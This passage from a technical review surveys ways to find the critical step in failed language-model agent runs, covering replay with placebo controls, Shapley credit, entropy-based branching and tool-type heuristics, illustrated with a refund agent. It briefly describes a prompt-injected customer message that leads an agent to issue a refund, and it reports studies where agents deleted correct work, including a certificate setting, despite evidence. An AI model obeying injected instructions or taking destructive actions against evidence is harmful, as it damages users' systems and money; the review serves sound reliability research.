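*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run, of which only one per run was the critical error. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other mistakes. A further 6.6% remained but did no harm, and 31.4% persisted to the end. The critical error is therefore difficult to identify, because a program that simply looks for something wrong will find too many candidates.

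TRAJDEBUG uses a language model to examine the run in three stages. The model first looks for steps that conflict with the instructions, an earlier result or the agent's reasoning, and it must quote both sides of each conflict. It then checks whether the agent fixed each mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect, such as an irreversible change, a violated instruction or a repair that took more than half the run. Finally, it chooses the critical error from the remaining candidates.

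TRAJDEBUG found the exact labelled step 34.1% of the time, averaged over seven sets of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that Qi and colleagues prompted directly, scored 31.3%. The model underlying TRAJDEBUG scored 25.7% without the three stages, so the stages helped. Accuracy was 52.8% on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, but 24.4% on software-engineering tasks, which averaged 120. Random guessing would find the right step in a 120-step run less than 1% of the time, so the diagnoses contain useful information. However, a tester who placed a fault only at the predicted step would usually miss the labelled one.

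These scores measure agreement with human readers, who may be wrong about the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, that avoids part of this problem. Each of its 12,326 labels comes from repeating the beginning of a run exactly and then injecting one error at a known step.

### Comparing a change with no change

A replay can succeed after a correction even if the correction didn't cause the success, because a language model may act differently each time. Suppose the refund agent has chosen the wrong order. If the tester replays the run from that point without changing anything, the agent still succeeds 45% of the time. A single successful replay with the right order is therefore weak evidence that the correction made the difference.

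*ReplayRCA* (2026) deals with this by comparing each changed action with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same process of restoring and continuing. In words, the score of a replacement action a′ at step t is

P(success with a′ at step t) − P(success with the original action at step t)

For the right order, this gives 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.50. This is a difference between two action values, so the first and fourth views measure the same thing when only the action changes. Replay needs no learned value estimates, and it can also change things other than the action, such as a tool's reply or an earlier message.

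The placebo also matters for judging diagnoses. Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks after adding TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis to the agent's instructions, and the average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Feedback from a plain prompt raised it almost as far, to 87.3%. The comparison didn't include reruns without feedback, so part of both gains may come from the second attempt itself.

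*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures a step's influence without supplying a better action. Several times, the program restores the state before the step, lets the same agent choose again and continues the run to the end. The paper's main example is also a refund. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules, and the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The payment follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier, so blaming the payment tool would be a mistake.

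Choosing again at an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later one. Suppose our refund agent chose the wrong order and paid. It succeeds 80% of the time if it chooses again from step A or step B, 45% of the time from just before the payment, and never after the payment. Step A looks as influential as step B, although the two search methods available at step A are equally good.

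Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. In this run, that step is the payment. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the selected step would be the choice of order, where the run first went wrong. A developer could examine the choice of order to prevent the mistake, or the payment to add a last check.

Some runs fail only if two particular steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. After a failure, choosing again at either step alone prevents 70% of failures. These two effects add up to 140%, but choosing again at both steps prevents only 91%.

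Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could change. In an artificial example of this kind, the program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to an irrelevant third step. The exact total is 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples, where the true causes are known. A test that injects only one fault per run has a similar problem, because it can miss pairs of faults that do harm only together.

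### Training on verified critical steps

*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for steps whose replacement turns a failure into a success and uses the successful replacements as repairs. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such replacements to train the agent. Guo and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2021. They replayed lost games with random actions at the critical steps and saved the actions that led to a win. This method raised win rates by only one to three percentage points in their three games. Li and colleagues instead take the alternatives from a stronger model.

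The method starts with failed runs of an eight-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions, then scores them and the agent's own action between 0 and 1. A step is a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65. For each such alternative, the program substitutes it for the agent's action and lets the original agent finish the run. If the run succeeds, the step counts as a verified critical step, and the agent is trained to prefer the alternative to its original action.

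The training used only about 16% of the steps. The agent's score on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 questions that require several steps and tools, rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. Training with the same judge's scores at every step, without replay, reached only 38.9%. On another set of 100 search questions, the verified steps raised the score from 23% to 29%. Li and colleagues also removed each stage in turn:

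| Method | GAIA-Text-103 | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and replay | 49.5% | 671 |
| Replay without screening | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Screening without replay | 43.6% | 4,126 |

On 103 questions, one percentage point is about one question, so the table doesn't show that screening improved accuracy. Screening did achieve similar accuracy with about a third of the training pairs. Leaving out replay lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, or about six questions, even though the agent had six times as many pairs to learn from. This is reasonably good evidence that many steps that look critical to a strong judge are not, and that checking them is worthwhile.

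The check is fairly weak because it has no control. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of replays whatever it does at a certain step. If all five alternatives pass the judge and the program replays each one once, there is an 83% chance that at least one replay succeeds. The step would then count as verified, even though the agent's choice there makes no difference. Replaying the original action a few times would catch many of these cases.

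Li and colleagues sorted a sample of the candidate steps by type of mistake. About 26% involved choosing the wrong tool or writing a poor query, 25% were reasoning errors and 13% were misunderstandings of the task. These proportions describe question answering, where the agent has few opportunities to cause lasting damage.

### What replaces the action

Whether a step appears critical depends on what the tester puts in its place. For the refund agent, the change in the chance of success is as follows, with step C measured after the right choice of order:

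| Replacement | B. Choose the order | C. Pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses again | 0 | 0 |
| A random choice | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| The worst choice | −0.35 | −0.95 |
| The best choice | +0.15 | +0.01 |

Li and colleagues look for better actions, so their method would pick out step B and give step C almost no weight. Cheng and colleagues force random actions, so their method would pick out step C first. The weighted and unweighted measures of value spread differ on these two steps in the same way.

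The result also depends on which model continues the run. If a more careful model took over after the wrong order and always noticed the mistake, the choice of order would hardly matter. Li and colleagues let the original agent finish each run because a correction that only a stronger model can follow up is of little use for training the weaker one. A tester should also let the agent under test continue, since the aim is to learn how that agent handles faults.

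### From changed actions to faults

The same subtraction can measure the effect of a fault:

F(h, f) = V(h) − V(h + f)

V(h) is the agent's chance of success after history h if the tools worked normally, and V(h + f) is its chance after the same history with fault f added. If the fault also changes the outside world, for example by preventing a payment, V(h + f) has to account for that change as well as the changed message. Editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent sees, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp make a similar distinction.

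Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount, but the reply times out. In 70% of cases, the agent checks the account, finds the payment and continues normally. In the other 30%, it pays again without checking and the task fails. Its chance of success falls from 0.96 to 0.7 × 0.96, or 0.67, so the effect of the fault is 0.29.

If the timeout comes before any money moves, the agent sees the same error message, but paying again is now correct. The only loss is the 1% risk of paying the wrong amount on the second attempt. The table compares these two faults with two that occur earlier in the task.

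| Fault | Value without it | Value with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer search times out once, and the agent tries again | 0.80 | 0.80 | About 0 |
| The order list shows wrong dates, and the agent picks the wrong order | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| The payment times out before any money moves | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| The payment goes through, but the reply times out | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

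The most damaging of the four faults occurs at a step that only reads data. The estimate of 0.35 may be too low, because it assumes the agent is as likely to notice the mistake as when it chooses wrongly by itself. But an agent that checked the order list again might see the same wrong dates.

The formula also covers dangers that value spread misses. Until the timeout, the agent has no reason to consider a second payment, so a list of its options wouldn't normally include one. The size of the effect depends on how the agent reacts to the timeout. If it paid again in only 5% of cases, the effect would fall from 0.29 to about 0.05.

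The 30% in the example is invented, but repeated actions are a real problem. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports fault-injection tests in which each of three baseline systems repeated an action's effect in 117 of 200 paired trials with known results, while a fourth system never did. Another 100 pairs in each comparison had unknown results. The large difference suggests that a fault's effect depends on both the language model and the software around it.

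### Restoring the right state

All of these comparisons assume that the replay begins in the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved each state, restored five copies of it and continued each copy with a fixed script instead of a language model. The copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

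The snapshots had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so the copies all met the same tool failures, but not always those of the original run. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the problem. Checking only the final result would also have missed it, because the result was the same in every case. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the missing information would have changed a critical-step score.

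An overly strict check can also reject replays that are good enough. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they required identical printed output, database changes and test results, 42 replays passed. Resetting the random numbers before each action raised this to 68. When they dropped the requirement for identical output, 66 passed without the reset and 70 with it, because most of the rejected replays differed only in the printed expiry times of login tokens.

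However, one pair of replays passed every check even though they differed. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out of an account and then tried to use an earlier login token. In one replay, the token still worked and the program changed a playlist, but in the other, the app rejected the token. The database records the researchers compared didn't contain all the information about which tokens were valid.

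Testing steps that use real services is even harder, because replaying the refund agent's payment 16 times on a live system would send real money. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses imitations instead. The effect measured in a copy of the shop is only as realistic as the copy. For example, a real payment provider might reject a second identical payment that the copy accepts.

### How many replays are enough

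If the true success rate is p, the rate measured over N replays has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.8 and 16 replays, the standard error is 0.10. Measuring an effect requires a comparison group as well, and the errors of both groups contribute to the result. With 16 replays in each group, the refund task gives:

| Change | True loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice of order | 0.10 | 0.15 |
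| A random payment | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| A timeout after the payment | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Sixteen replays are enough to detect the effect of a random payment and usually enough to suggest that the timeout has an effect, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the choice of order. For that step, a 95% margin of error of 0.10 would require about 142 replays in each group.

Ranking many steps makes the problem worse. Suppose none of the 40 steps in a run matters and the agent always has an 80% chance of success. With 16 replays in each group at every step, the largest measured loss would still be about 0.3 on average, by chance. A tester who selects the steps with the largest measured losses should therefore measure them again with new replays.

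Using the same random numbers in both groups can reduce the variation, but Shah notes that this is difficult once the language model's histories diverge. Models on shared servers may also give different answers to identical input, even when set to always select the most likely token.

Sixteen replays from every step of a 40-step run take 13,120 steps, equal to 328 complete runs, and the comparison groups double that. Li and colleagues avoided most of this computation by replaying only promising alternatives. Their judging and replays used about 168 million tokens per round of training, 19% more than judging every step without replay. But the judge still had to read every step, so a score that needs less computation and could narrow the choice of steps would be valuable.

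## Does an agent's confidence mark the critical steps?

An agent's own probabilities could be used to score how critical each step is, since the model computes them whenever it acts. But researchers interpret them in opposite ways. Those who study game-playing agents usually treat confidence as the sign of a critical step, because a trained agent should strongly prefer one action when the others would lead to much worse results. Many who train language models look for uncertainty instead, because runs diverge where the model could easily have continued differently.

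### Opposite rankings of the same four steps

The table gives the refund agent's entropy in bits, so an even choice between two options scores 1. The probability gap is the probability of the most likely action minus that of the least likely. Lin and colleagues used it to time their attacks in games.

| Step | Entropy (bits) | Probability gap | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the customer | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0 |
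| B. Choose the order | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C. Pay | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| D. Confirm by email | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who targeted the steps with the highest entropy first would start with the wording of the email and end with the payment. Targeting the largest probability gap first would put the payment first and the choice of order second, and these are the two steps where a wrong choice matters. When every step has two options, the two rankings are opposite, because entropy falls as the gap grows. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows only that ranking by entropy can pick the wrong step, not how often it does.

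With more options, an agent can be undecided between good actions while being confident that another is bad. Suppose the refund agent had two equally good ways to pay the right amount, each with probability 0.49, and one way to pay the wrong amount, with probability 0.02. The entropy would be 1.12 bits, higher than at any step in the table, although a mistake would cost as much as before. Only the agent's confidence that the third action is bad tells us anything about the stakes.

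The probability gap is less informative when a language model chooses its next token. Some of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary always have a probability close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the probability of the most likely token.

### Why confidence might reflect value

Confidence would reveal differences in value exactly if the policy were a softmax of the action values. For any two actions a and b, we would then have

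ln( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ) / T

and a developer who knew the temperature T could read the difference in value from the probabilities. The refund agent doesn't fit this formula. T would have to be about 0.59 at step B and 0.21 at step C, and no temperature explains why the agent prefers one of two equally good search methods at step A.

A game-playing agent's confidence may mark the critical steps better than a language model's, because the agent tries each action many times and sees the effect on its score. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may be confident because an action is customary or because a sentence has only one natural ending, whether or not the outcome depends on that choice.

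Grushin and colleagues tested how well such a proxy score works in games. They trained one agent with the A3C algorithm and one with APE-X on each of two games, Pong and Beamrider. For the A3C agents, the proxy was the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest action probabilities. For the APE-X agents, which output values, it was the difference between the largest and smallest value. They compared the proxy with the true criticality, measured by replay, at 1,000 moments for each agent. Most moments have a low proxy score, so they drew some at random and chose others to cover the whole range of scores.

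The link between the proxy and true criticality was noisy. With the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action rarely did much harm unless the proxy was above 5, but many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, the true criticality of four random actions didn't rise steadily with the proxy. The network seems to have underestimated the importance of moments with proxy values between 4 and 8, although the agent won nearly every point. An agent can therefore play well even if its confidence is a poor guide to criticality.

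Grushin and colleagues made the noisy proxy useful by using it to estimate the agent's safety margin. In symbols, the margin at step t for a loss limit of ζ is

s(t, ζ) = max { n : c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ ≤ n }

Here c is true criticality and n is the number of random actions in a row. If the limit on c for the refund agent is 0.20, the safety margin at step C is zero, because one random payment gives a c of 0.47. At step B the margin is at least one, because one random choice of order gives a c of 0.10.

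Measuring the margin exactly would require replays at every moment, so the researchers estimate it while the agent plays. They find the level that true criticality stayed below in 95% of earlier moments with proxy scores similar to the current one. They do this for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. The estimated margin is the largest of these numbers whose level is within the limit, provided the levels for all smaller numbers are too. On moments held back for testing, true criticality stayed below the estimated level in 93% to 100% of cases. When the proxy often misses critical moments, this caution causes false alarms, as the margins become small even where the agent is safe.

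The method still worked as a warning of losses. In Beamrider, 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's came at the smallest 5% of safety margins. Both figures are well above the 5% we would expect if losses were unrelated to the margins. However, these losses followed the agents' own mistakes, and a further disturbance wouldn't always change the result when an agent is already about to lose.

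### The case for uncertainty

Researchers who train language models look at probabilities for a different reason, which is to find steps where letting the model choose again would produce different results it can learn from. A confident agent would nearly always repeat its choice, which is why the payment has such a low policy-weighted variance. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee a benefit, though, since the email has the highest entropy of the four steps but no variance.

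*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that uncertainty marks critical steps. The researchers measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 (in natural logarithms), while the top fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were typically words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones were typically word endings and parts of formulas.

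A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained on every token. An eight-billion-parameter model did about as well either way. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. This is strong evidence that uncertain tokens are useful to train on, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about which tokens decide the answer, because the researchers compared whole groups of tokens and didn't replace individual ones to see whether the answer changed.

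Another of their experiments fits the view from games surprisingly well. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the model makes unlikely choices, separately at uncertain tokens and at the rest. Raising it at the uncertain tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, which could even make the model write nonsense. Forcing unlikely choices does more damage where the model is confident, such as in the middle of a word or formula, because an unlikely choice there is usually a mistake.

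Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning hardly changed where the model was uncertain. After training, more than 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the original model. The pattern seems to come mostly from what the model had already learned about text, and only a little from rewards. The researchers suggest that language models have different entropy patterns from traditional reinforcement-learning agents because of this prior knowledge and the need to write readable text. If so, an argument about confidence that works for a Pong player may not work for a refund agent.

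### Uncertainty after a tool call

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* studies reasoning without tools. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) measured entropy in two kinds of tool-using agent, one that uses a search engine and one that runs Python code. In both, entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and search results caused a larger rise than Python output. The paper's training method therefore explores alternative continuations at these points.

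Later methods narrow the choice further. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) discourages repeated branching when several tool calls in a row have high entropy, so that one uncertain stretch doesn't use up the extra attempts. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) encourages exploration only at the most uncertain tokens after successful tool calls, and excludes a run from the update if every call in it failed. Excluding those runs may be sensible for teaching an agent to use working tools, but it would discard some of the runs needed to train an agent to cope with faults.

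The rise in entropy shows that the agent has something new to interpret, but not that the interpretation affects the result. The rise also comes too late for a tester who has to decide whether to alter a tool's reply before the agent reads it. The tester could first run the task without faults, find the replies followed by high entropy, and go back and alter one of them.

*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that uncertainty is useful for choosing branches in agent tasks. A small model learns from a larger one, which scores every token the small model writes. For each task, the small model completes one run, then restarts twice from each of up to three points in that run. The researchers tried several ways of choosing those points and tested the trained models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment.

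| Way of choosing the points | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 46.3% |
| Entropy only | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| Disagreement between the two models only | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| Entropy and disagreement | 57.9% | 55.2% |

Choosing branch points by entropy beat choosing them at random on both sets. The combined difference is 16 tasks out of 274, which could be partly chance, but entropy also led by about three points in the same comparison on mathematics. The larger model's scores provided the training signal, so even a branch that led to the same result could be useful. The gains therefore don't show that the chosen points decided success.

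Chen and colleagues also compared the branches' actions with those of the original run. When they chose points by entropy and disagreement together, the model took exactly the same actions in 26% of the branches in ALFWorld and 52% of those in WebShop, a simulated online store, even though it had chosen again at an uncertain point.

The size of the unit over which uncertainty is measured also matters. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) found that high-entropy tokens, where the model is most uncertain, cluster in short stretches of text, so branches from them often explore the same small part of a solution. On mathematics problems, the chance of finding at least one correct solution was 17.3% with branches from the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy, 13.3% with evenly spaced branches,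 12.0% with branches at the highest-entropy tokens and 10.0% with random branches.

### Finding forks by what happens afterwards

A more direct way to find where runs divide is to let the model continue from each point and compare the results. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. They recorded one answer and the likely alternatives to each of its tokens. For each alternative, they had the model write a batch of new endings and noted the final answers. The distribution of answers at token t is

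o_t = Σ p(w) · o_{t,w}

where p(w) is the probability of writing token w at that point and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after it. A token is a fork if o_t changes abruptly there, or if an alternative token leads to a clearly different distribution.

For one question about an actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of the response. From that token on, almost all the endings gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks were predictable, such as a choice between two years. Others came at punctuation marks or small words such as "that" and "who", where a reader would hardly expect one.

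The study is often relevant to claims about uncertainty, but it defines forks by results rather than entropy. A token can have high entropy without being a fork if all its alternatives lead to the same answer. Like entropy, the method considers only tokens that the model is reasonably likely to write, so it would probably miss a rare mistake such as a wrong payment.

Bigelow and colleagues also point out that the last tokens of an answer are nearly certain once the model has written the reasoning before them. An agent's final action may look confident for the same reason. If the refund agent has already chosen the wrong order, it may be almost certain about the amount to pay, so we couldn't use its confidence at the payment to judge whether the refund is right.

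*Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences instead of single tokens. Resampling a token may change only the phrasing, but a sentence is closer to a step in an argument, and resampling it can change the idea. For a tool-using agent, the natural unit would be a complete cycle of reasoning and tool call.

### Forking where the expected answer changes

Writing many endings from every point is too slow for routine training. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests a cheaper method, which interrupts a reasoning model at line breaks and asks for its answer. The program adds a short phrase, "So the final answer is", and reads the probabilities of the next token. It then compares the distributions p and q from two consecutive line breaks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

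JS(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. A large value means the text between the line breaks changed the answer the model would give. The program then forks the run just before that text.

The researchers prove that the probability of the correct answer's first token can't have changed by more than √(2·JS). For example, a JS divergence of 0.005 limits the change to 0.10. This bound applies only to the answer the model gives when interrupted. A model that would answer wrongly at that point might still find the right answer if it kept reasoning.

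Before any training, they compared the probe with other methods on four models and two sets of questions, AIME and the science test GPQA-Diamond. At up to 128 line breaks in each solution, they had the model write 16 completions and used the share that were correct as the value at that point. They then used each method to pick ten points and drew straight lines between the values there to see how closely the lines matched the full curve. The table shows the total error for some of the methods, averaged over the four models, where lower is better.

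| Method | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ten points | 2.87 | 4.50 |
| Answer probe | 4.07 | 5.99 |
| Line breaks, ignoring content | 4.09 | 6.06 |
| Entropy | 4.10 | 6.04 |
| Random | 4.17 | 6.13 |

Entropy was no better than picking line breaks without looking at the content. In one solution, six of the ten points with the highest entropy were in a late stretch where all 16 completions already succeeded. Entropy was still high there because the model could phrase the remaining text in several ways, even though its answer was settled. The points selected by entropy covered a total change in value of 0.44, compared with 1.56 for those selected by the answer probe.

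The probe did better on that solution than it did on average. Across all the models, it closed only 7% to 9% of the distance between random choice and the best possible points, while entropy closed 5% to 6%. Some of the remaining distance can't be closed, because the best possible points also fit chance variation in the 16 completions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the best method was one that tracks changes in the model's expected answer, but it did so by reading the model's internal activity rather than by using the answer probe.

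The training results support the probe more clearly. The researchers trained three other models on mathematics and on programming. Each original solution had one fork with two continuations, and the researchers changed only the rule for placing the fork. In place of entropy, they used a closely related measure, the average surprise of the tokens in each stretch of text. The scores are percentages at each model's best checkpoint.

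| Model and subject | Midpoint | Entropy | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, programming | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| Nemotron-9B, programming | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 |

The probe beat entropy in five of the six cases and tied in the other. Entropy did worse than cutting the solution at its midpoint in four of the six cases. For Nemotron on programming, the midpoint also beat the probe. The differences for Qwen are small, and the researchers suggest this is because even a well-placed fork often produced no differing answers to compare. In a small check, new continuations from a trained version of Qwen reached the same final answer 63% of the time.

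None of these tasks involved tools. A mathematics problem has one final answer that the program can request at any time, whereas a refund changes the shop's records. A developer could ask the refund agent which order it intends to refund and for how much, and look for the steps where the reply changes. This might not work as well as it does in mathematics, because a tool may not do what the agent expects.

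### Where tool-using agents can be helped

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, compared uncertainty with measured results for agents that act in simulated environments. They recorded 1,864 runs by two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then returned to every step except the last, inserted a message meant to help the agent, and let it continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of help: the agent's reflection on its progress, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on earlier failures. The effect of help m at step t is

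Δ_m(τ, t) = S(run with help) − S(original run)

where S is the task score. The full set contains about 82,000 continuations. For each step, the researchers also calculated 14 uncertainty scores from the model's probabilities, including several based on entropy.

Uncertainty predicted fairly well which runs would fail. In AppWorld, a classifier using all 14 uncertainty scores rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one up to 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

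Uncertainty was a poor guide to where advice would help. Li and colleagues ranked the steps within each failed run twice, once by uncertainty and once by the effect of advice based on earlier failures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The best uncertainty score, P(True), which comes from asking the model whether its own step is right, had a median correlation of only 0.15. Every score had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs. The scores that were best at identifying failed runs were not the best at finding the steps where advice helped.

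The correlation may be weak partly because each effect comes from a single continuation, so chance variation would hide part of even a strong link. Steps also ranked differently under each kind of help, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.19, so there may be no single ranking for uncertainty to match. Still, for every combination of model and kind of help, the step with the highest P(True) uncertainty was the most helpful one more often than a random step was.

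A model trained on the measured effects, using all 14 scores together, did better. It chose whether and where to intervene, and raised the average score by 7.8 points across 12 combinations of environment, agent and timing. Uncertainty can therefore be useful to developers, but only after they run many replays to learn what the scores mean for a particular agent. The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute. When asked how confident it was, Gemma gave the maximum at 86% of its steps.

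These findings are about help, which improves the result, so they don't show where faults would worsen it. For example, help adds almost nothing at the refund agent's payment step, but a forced mistake there would ruin the run. Inserting a message into a successful run is closer to a fault, because it can spoil the run. Doing this at a random step in AppWorld lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. A useful first test would be to compare this damage with the agent's uncertainty at each step.

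### Uncertainty about wording, action and outcome

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose the text of a step determines which action the agent takes. Its total entropy then splits into three parts:

H(text) = H(text | action) + H(action | result) + I(action; result)

H(text | action) is uncertainty about wording, since different sentences can lead to the same tool call. I(action; result) is the information the action gives about whether the task will succeed. H(action | result) is the uncertainty about the action that would remain if we knew the result.

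A step's entropy is an upper limit on how much we can learn about the result from its action. In the refund task, most or all of the entropy at three of the four steps is unrelated to the result. The 0.97 bits at step A reflect a choice of action, but knowing which search method the agent chose doesn't help predict the result. At step B, 0.22 of the 0.88 bits concern the result, and at step C, 0.04 of the 0.08 bits do. The full bit at step D reflects only wording, if we count both emails as the same action.

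A developer can remove most of the uncertainty about wording by sampling several next steps and comparing only their tools and arguments. Measuring the uncertainty about the result requires replays or a substitute such as the answer probe. For a tester who plans to force a rare mistake, even this measure has the same weakness as the policy-weighted variance, because it ranks the payment far below the choice of order.

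### What would settle the question for tool use

The missing experiment would measure uncertainty and the effect of faults at the same steps of the same runs. Researchers would record the agent's uncertainty about wording, action and outcome before each tool call, and again after the tool's normal reply. They would then restore the state from just before the call, inject a fault of fixed type and duration, and compare the success rate with that of fault-free replays.

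Researchers would also have to compare steps that use the same tool. An agent may be confident when making payments because they follow a routine, and a fault in a payment may be damaging because money moves. Confidence would then correlate with damage across the whole run, even if it didn't indicate which payments were risky.

If faults do the most harm where the agent was confident, the view from games carries over to tool use. If they do the most harm where it was uncertain about its action, a tester could use entropy to choose which steps to target, after removing differences in wording. Which of these holds may well depend on the fault. Wrong dates in the order list cause harm where the refund agent is choosing between two orders, but a lost reply after the payment causes harm at a step where the agent was 99% sure what to do.

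Such an experiment would need about 350 independent steps to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, even if the effect of each fault were known exactly. Replaying each step 16 times with the fault and 16 times without it would take 11,200 replays. Measurement noise and the similarity of steps within a run would raise that number, but Li and colleagues ran 82,000 continuations, so a study of this size is practical in simulated environments.

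## Are writes, payments and deletions the critical steps of language-model agents?

The type of tool an agent calls is even easier to use as a proxy for criticality than entropy, because a developer can list the tools that write, pay or delete before the agent has run. If these commit points are the critical steps, a tester can aim faults at them by tool name. The objection is that a write often only carries out a mistake the agent made earlier, while reading, searching or planning.

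### The case for commit points

Any mistake that does lasting harm has to pass through a commit point. A reliable check just before the refund agent's payment could therefore stop the payment if either the order or the amount is wrong.

Some agents also have the right information and go wrong only when they act. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a correct result and then sent them a message that wrongly blamed the result for a later problem. The agents could not access the facts that would settle the dispute, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved certificate setting for an error on a website. GPT-5.6-Sol deleted the setting even though it had recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that the deletion would disable secure connections to the site.

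Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of its runs. In 59% of those runs, it had cited the evidence for leaving the work alone before changing it. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then acted on it, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. The stronger model's failures are the better argument for commit points, because it often acted against evidence it had read correctly.

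### The case for earlier steps

Nearly all of the refund agent's wrong payments begin at step B, when it chooses the order. A fault in the payment tool would not reveal why the agent chooses the wrong order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces back failures in real runs and shows that they can follow the same pattern.

Faults can also do damage when an agent has nothing to write. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) disturbed tool replies in ways meant to keep every task solvable. Some replies were incomplete, some contained false information, and others reported that the tool had failed. The tests included two sets of questions that agents answer by searching, with no records to change and no money to send. On these, 24 of 25 model configurations scored lower when replies were disturbed, and the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

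The average fell further, from 0.64 to 0.42, on customer-service tasks in which agents can change records. That fits the idea that faults do more harm when an agent can write, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues also disturbed replies from read-only tools in the customer-service tasks, so we can't attribute the larger fall to writes.

### What tool type adds to entropy

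*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* combines uncertainty with tool type to choose which steps to replay when it trains software-engineering agents. Its formula is

score = H × (1 + 0.6 × w)

where H is the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call. The weight w is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running selected tests, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. The method replays up to four steps per run, and only steps with an entropy above 0.4.

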